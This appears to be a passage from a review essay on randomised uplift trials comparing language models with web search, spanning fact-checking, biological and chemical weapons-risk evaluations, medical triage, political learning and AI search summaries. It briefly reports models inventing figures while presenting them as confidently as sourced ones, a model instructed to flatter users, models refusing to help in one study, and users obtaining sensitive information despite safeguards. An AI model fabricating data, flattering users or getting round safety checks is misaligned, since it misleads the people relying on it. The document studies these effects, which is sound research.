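Suppose the success rates are 40%, 52% and 60%. Of the 20 points of uplift, 12 come from better retrieval and eight from generation.

The full model and the quoting model would need the same search system, or the eight-point difference would partly reflect what each one found. Even then, the trial would not fully separate retrieval from generation, because a model that picks four passages about two film directors has already worked out which facts the answer needs. The difference would also measure the benefit of generation only for people who already had good passages, and people without them might benefit more or less. The trial would have to be large, because detecting a rise from 52% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 600 people per group, compared with about 100 for a rise from 40% to 60%.

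Some fact-checking experiments already use parts of this design. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked people to judge claims as true or false, with 16 people in each group. Those with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time, and those who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, based on the same passages, were right 74% of the time. Retrieval alone was enough for almost all of the gain in accuracy, while generation cut the time per claim from 2.53 minutes to 1.01. People who saw both the passages and the explanation were no more accurate than those who saw only the passages.

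Jain and colleagues also found that search results and quotes helped people, but that the AI's reasoning added nothing overall. Irons and colleagues connect such results to older research on automation, which found that automating information gathering often helps people, but automating decisions makes them worse at noticing errors.

These experiments don't show how much generation adds in an uplift trial. The participants judged claims written by someone else, and a person who has to produce a diagnosis or a plan may get much more from a model that can compose one. In the 2023 experiment, the unaided participants also had no search engine, and the version of ChatGPT used is long out of date.

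Other studies keep the search results the same and add generated text. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people on a social science search engine with and without a short AI summary of the top five results. People reported a lower workload and more confidence with the summaries, but the differences were not statistically significant. They rarely expanded the summaries, so the test was weak. Agarwal and Sen used their extension to make a similar comparison with over 1,000 people in three groups, but recorded clicks and satisfaction rather than whether people reached correct answers.

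In one task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants received the main scientific paper they needed. The model group scored 53% and the control group 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model group did better on the other seven sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need for a search that a model would have made easier. But the result may have had other causes, because the models did not have the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the participants' instructions were missing a section.

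### Cheaper substitutes for a trial

Trials are slow and expensive, and each new model requires recruiting new people, so developers often rely on cheaper evidence. The simplest is the model's score on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that this can be a poor guide to what people achieve with the model. On one test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%, perhaps because the novices ignored good advice or asked for it poorly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices using models scored 28%, higher than the best model alone, which scored 21%.

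A benchmark also has no control group whose score can be subtracted. In *CANDY*, the model alone correctly judged 78% of the older claims, but no one could have predicted from that figure that one group would gain 21 points and another 12.

A comparison with experts puts a score in context, but it doesn't measure uplift either. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28% and experts without them scored 22%. The uplift was large because novices with only the internet scored 5%. If the internet-only novices had scored 26%, novices with models would still have beaten the experts, but the models would have added only 2 percentage points. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and more time might have raised their scores.

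An uplift trial can leave people out by running the same model with and without search. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) used this method to test how well models design scientific experiments. With search, GPT-5.2's total score fell from 18.22 to 16.77, while Grok-4's rose from 12.55 to 13.12. These differences measure what retrieval adds to a model. The effect on a person may differ, because a person might ignore irrelevant pages that distract the model. Even without search, the model can recall facts from its training, so that version doesn't test generation alone.

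Companies could also get evidence from real users at little extra cost. They often release a product to some users before others, and one practitioner suggested comparing the two groups while only one has access. If the order of release depends on something unrelated to the users' abilities, such as server capacity, the comparison comes close to a randomised trial.

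## Uplift trials in biology and other hazardous fields

A model that helps a student learn laboratory work could also help someone make a biological weapon, so developers and governments want to know how much it adds to what a person could do with an internet search. They have similar concerns about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because letting people attempt an attack would be unethical, researchers ask participants to answer questions or write plans for experts to grade, or to do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

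The best-known early studies, both from 2024, found no statistically significant uplift. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack using the internet, either alone or with a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 among 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and the average gains in accuracy and completeness were less than one point out of ten.

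### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked there for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

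Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

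The trial was uninformative on this outcome because few people in either group succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, expected 12% without models and 27% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

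The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that treats the tasks as related but not identical, so that results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed at such a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with language models, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the result is better treated as an estimate to retest than as confirmation that language models help.

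Models seem to have helped people get further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because someone who never starts a task misses all its steps. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

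The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives against differences between the groups.

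### Faster requests, but no better choices

Model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials about as often. This suggests that undetected errors limited the benefit. A model can write a plausible list in seconds, but a novice may not know enough to spot a wrong item. The participants' chat records support this explanation, showing that models often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect sequences on the DNA assembly task.

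A later analysis of these records by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Many people had expected the main obstacle to be a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. More accurate text would do little to overcome that obstacle, but if wrong advice also held people back, a more accurate model might raise the success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues show that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026.

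Tacit knowledge probably mattered too. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. That comparison was not randomised, and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

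Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Other laboratory trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that gave some novices ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others the internet alone. It had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

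### Large gains on written and computer tasks

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, was entirely computer-based. Its main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 in favour of novices with models. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without, while experts without models scored 31%. On one coding task, novices scored 78% with models and 17% without.

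These results come from two small groups. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition. Comparing each of the ten with themselves reduces the effect of differences in ability, but it doesn't make them representative of novices in general, however many questions they answer. Most people on the written tasks were paid staff, and some participants in the study had experience of testing language models.

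Models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. Most model users (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, but greater deference to the models was associated with better scores. Some novices may therefore have rejected correct advice. People may also have deferred more on questions that the models were more likely to answer correctly, in which case deference itself did not raise their scores.

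Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both conditions. When people said they were 100% confident, their answers were correct about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

It is also unclear which kind of help mattered most. 35% of model users said explanations of concepts were most useful, 25% said finding information and 12% said error detection. But when the researchers used language models to classify the written responses, correction of major errors rose by 37 percentage points with model access, one of the largest increases. The interval around that estimate runs from 6 to 67 points, so it is weak evidence that error correction caused the gains.

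According to the abstract, 89.6% of model users "reported little difficulty" in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards against dangerous requests. The analysis supports only the weaker claim that these users gave no indication of difficulty, since they could have met refusals without mentioning them.

### Starting a plan and revising one

Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had some education in the relevant science but were not experts, and the nuclear part required no background. They wrote plans for fictional attacks, and nobody carried anything out. The paper reports 527 usable participants, although the groups it lists add up to 531.

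The researchers divided people into three groups. One group wrote a plan with internet search alone on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. Another wrote a plan with internet search alone and then stopped. The last group had the model from the start and also worked for only one day. This allowed two separate estimates:

generative uplift = average score of plans begun with the model − average score of plans begun without it

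revisionist uplift = average score of plans after revision with the model − average score of the same people's original plans

A model that drafts well may be poor at improving someone else's work, or the reverse. In at least one of the four domains, one of the two estimates was positive and the other negative, and both were statistically significant.

A weakness of the revisionist estimate is that nobody revised a plan without the model. People might have improved their plans on the second day anyway, after a night's rest and with more time to search. A group that revised with internet search alone would have shown how much plans improve without the model.

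Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped. The researchers called uplift "material" only if, in both the generative and the revisionist comparison, the same measure rose by at least 10% of its range and the increase was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

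| Domain | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why the quality of a model's output does not measure uplift. The experts rated the instructions about equally highly in both domains, but only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. People may already have been able to find good chemical information by searching, or may not have been able to use the model's instructions well. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

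A "no" in the table also doesn't mean the model had no effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting each of two real effects has only a 64% chance of detecting both, if the tests are independent. In the chemical domain, the model improved some non-scientific parts of existing plans, but not enough to meet the standard.

The model was an unreleased version that the researchers do not name. Amazon then added training and content filters to address the radiological result. The paper's conclusion reports in one sentence, without scores, that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

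### Trials by Anthropic and the UK government

Anthropic publishes some of its own trials in system cards, the documents it releases with new models. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of one of Anthropic's risk decisions, the company already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic's assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

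In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Their protocols were significantly better than those of the group with only internet access, according to the card, but that group had only six people and the card does not name the statistical test.

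The comparison between models is also uncertain. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, or the difference may be chance. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures in five runs without a human partner, so the human participants added no visible benefit on this measure.

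The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift "significant", but its summary of the chemical results gives no scores for either group. With only three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result considerably.

Testers also reported that the model presented derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, interpolated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to derive the quantities again independently.

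Some exercises that Anthropic presents as evidence of uplift had no control group. In one, biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to design a defence against a crop disease. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team did the work without AI, so the time saved is based on the graders' estimate. Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. Even if all six teams had been equally good, teams of general biologists would have taken the top two places one time in five.

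Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and the specialist teams scored slightly higher. Among people who tried to find dangerous uses for the model, those who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The card's results from human testers include no internet-only group. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because such trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

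The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published a larger estimate in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The ratio alone doesn't show how many percentage points the gain was, and it covers only writing a protocol, not carrying it out.

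Transformer also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Their success alone doesn't demonstrate uplift. Active Site had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, but more than half of its internet-only group managed it.

### Why the results differ

Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two 2025 studies of novices. With a success rate of 5% in the control group, Zhang and colleagues' odds-ratio interval corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold increase in success. Active Site's estimate for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62-fold, so the two ranges barely overlap. Model age doesn't explain the gap either, because both studies used leading models from roughly the first half of 2025.

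The kind of work is a more likely explanation. On a written test, a person can submit a model's answer unchanged, and 80.5% of the model users in the Scale AI and SecureBio study reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the answer into living cells or a correct piece of DNA, which adds manual work and more chances for an error to spoil the result. A mistake there can also matter more, since using the wrong material can waste days, while an error in a written answer may lose one mark.

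The outcome a study measures also affects how much uplift it finds. Active Site saw progress on nearly every step but none on completion, and Anthropic's biologists avoided most of the critical failures but wrote no complete protocol. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent. With an average of 4.3 failures per protocol, fewer than 1% of protocols would have none. Halving the average would raise that share to about 10%, and halving it again to about 33%. A trial that counts only complete successes may therefore show little change while models improve substantially, and then a large change when they improve further.

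The trials also differed in whether they tested novices or experts. Novices have more to gain from a model but catch fewer of its mistakes, so a trial of one group cannot replace a trial of the other.

A higher success rate in a trial would not translate directly into a higher risk either, since a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid detection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found fivefold uplift. They therefore did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

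The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an account of the Active Site trial by one of the trial's co-authors, who puts the cost at $1.9 million. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. Each trial would test several models, because most of the cost is fixed once participants have been recruited.

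## Chatbots compared with search engines in everyday tasks

Most people who ask a chatbot a question could have typed it into a search engine instead, so search is the natural control for everyday tasks. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to use one or the other for tasks ranging from choosing a car to deciding whether to call an ambulance for a headache.

### Choosing between two cars

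In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and to pick the better of two cars. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, so choosing between them required four measurements and a calculation. The researchers recruited 90 people in the spring of 2023. Some used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and gave no links.

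People with the tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with search. On the first four decisions, which involved popular cars, the tool group was right 95.3% of the time and the search group was right 92.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the fifth decision because the tool often mixed up one car's cargo space figures for seats up and seats folded down. On that decision, 47% of the tool group were right, compared with 93% of the search group.

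All 51 people with the tool chose the car its answers favoured. Of these, 27 received a wrong answer and chose wrongly, and 24 received accurate answers and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. Of the 30 people who asked only one question, 23 were wrong, and most of those had pasted in the whole comparison. All 11 who asked four or more questions were right. They may have looked up the measurements one at a time and done the comparison themselves, although people who ask more questions may also be more careful in other ways.

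The reported statistics match 27 correct answers from 29 people in the search group, so the analysis seems to cover 80 of the 90 recruits. The gap between the groups is too wide to be explained by uneven dropout, which can bias a comparison. If the search group had included ten more people and all ten had answered wrongly, 69% of the group would still have been right.

The researchers picked the last task to make the tool fail, so the 47% does not estimate how often people go wrong in ordinary use. On these averages, people with the tool would make more correct decisions overall only if fewer than about 6% of tasks were like the last one. They would still finish in half the time, and they enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10 for search. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, although more than half of the people with the tool had just acted on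 a wrong answer.

A second experiment tested whether a warning would help. In it, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3, which, unlike GPT-3.5, provided the probability it had assigned to each number it wrote. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, another saw those in red and the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. On the task designed to produce an error, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

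The coloured highlights worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who began that task by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with no more than 2 of 19 without them. Asking again helped because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every question after the first, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The highlights in the *HoT* experiment had the opposite effect, but they marked the facts the model had used rather than numbers likely to be wrong.

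### Working out what is wrong with a patient

A model that can find the right answer may still not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with conditions such as gallstones or pneumonia. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Between August and October 2024, one group did this with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

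When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition, 1.76 times those of the model users. If a third of model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so at those odds.

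Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. The researchers examined 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

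People then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, not much better than a random pick from the suggestions.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases, models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using the models scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than people did.

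The rheumatology students mentioned at the start did gain from a model, perhaps because their training helped them judge its suggestions. Bean and colleagues also used common conditions that many people recognise, and note that results might differ for rare ones.

### Learning about politics

Looking up a political issue involves many claims, so a single error may do less damage than in a choice between two cars. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics and then rated all 16 statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings would have changed without research.

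The trials had 2,858 participants, but only the first trial, with 1,147, compared chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral) with search engines. Researching the statements made people believe true ones more and false ones less, by about the same amount in both groups. People using chatbots took 17.9 minutes on average, about two minutes less than those using search. The other 1,711 participants all used GPT-4o. Instructing it to flatter users' existing views, or to argue for a randomly chosen side, made no detectable difference to what they came to believe.

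The data are too imprecise to establish the claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search. On the scale of the statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Equivalence would require the whole interval to fall within that range, but the interval is more than twice as wide. The benefit of research could plausibly be anywhere from about a third smaller to half larger with a chatbot than with search.

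The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The trial supports this conclusion for fears of large effects from short sessions with these models. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found little difference in learning between ChatGPT and Google in two national US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used either one learned more than people with no help.

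A chatbot may have a clearer advantage when it draws on a good source. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a conventional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence. The comparison does not cover finding a trustworthy source, which is much of what a search engine is for.

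### Using what one has learned

Rating a statement requires much less knowledge than explaining a topic to someone else. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments in which they asked 10,462 people to research a topic and then write advice about it. Hedrih (2026) describes the first four in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden.

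People who learned from a model's summaries spent less time on their research and reported learning fewer new things than people who used web search. They also put less thought into the advice they then wrote, which was shorter and more like other people's. In a separate experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. These raters found the advice based on a model's summaries less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

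The second experiment is the most informative about synthesis because all 1,979 participants received the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. The difference therefore can't come from one tool finding better material. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn by finding sources and combining them, and that a ready-made summary removes this work. If so, a synthesised answer saves readers some effort that would have taught them something.

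Adding links did not solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, ChatGPT's answers included website links, but only about one person in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Melumad suggests in a ScienceAlert article that models are better suited to quick facts than to deep knowledge.

These results depend mostly on participants' own reports and the advice they wrote, which measure their knowledge indirectly. Their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so those with a neat summary had little reason to do more. Someone who really had to plant the garden might ask more questions.

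### Google with and without its summaries

Assigned tasks can't show what people do when they search for their own reasons. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Search* that most research has used controlled experiments or data from single platforms. Agarwal and Sen ran a more natural test with their browser extension, which hid Google's AI Overviews. It ran on each participant's own computer for two weeks in January and February 2026.

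The trade publication PPC Land reports that 396 of the 1,065 participants saw Google as usual, 374 had the summaries hidden, and the rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. On searches that would normally have produced a summary, hiding it raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. The share of searches that ended without a visit to any website fell from 73% to 54%. On searches that would not have produced a summary, the first two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

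At the end of the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), people rated their overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the two groups. Agarwal and Sen had registered this survey as a secondary outcome before the experiment began.

The summaries may still add something users value, since people rated Google as a whole and summaries appeared on only about 41% of searches. If a summary made each of those searches 0.2 points better on the five-point scale, the average over all searches would rise by only about 0.08. People with summaries were as satisfied after visiting fewer websites, which may mean that the summaries saved them effort. But they had few chances to notice an error, since links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

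People in the AI Mode group were 1.14 points less satisfied than the control group, which averaged about 4. Many participants left the AI Mode group or found a way round using it. Those who disliked it most were probably the most likely to do so, and if they were, the true drop was larger. The group had to use AI Mode even to find a particular website, so the result is a poor guide to how people feel about a chatbot they have chosen to use.

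### Which outcome improved

| Trial | Model or product | Better with AI | About the same | Worse with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | Speed, satisfaction | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, autumn 2024 | None | Choice of action | Naming conditions |
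| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral | Speed | Belief in true and false statements | None |
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT and AI Overviews, published in 2025 | Speed | None | Quality of advice, reported learning |
| Agarwal and Sen | AI Overviews, early 2026 | None | Satisfaction | None |

The table covers only the main results described here. A claim of uplift over search has to name the outcome, because the same people decided faster with GPT-3.5, enjoyed it more and were much more often wrong when it erred. Spending less time on a task can count for or against a model. Spatharioti and colleagues treat it as a gain in efficiency, whereas Melumad and Yun treat it as a sign that people learned less. Which view is right depends on whether the person needed to make a decision or understand the subject.

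Only the experiment on Google's summaries clearly tested a system from 2026. Newer models are probably less likely to confuse two measurements of a car and better at asking a patient about missing symptoms. But people may check answers even less often once errors become rare, so the trials with older models can't show how well people would do with current ones.

Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots that mostly relied on their training with search that had no AI features, and neither is typical now. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* adds a third condition, closer to how people can now work, in which students can use AI to develop a first answer and a search engine to check the facts.
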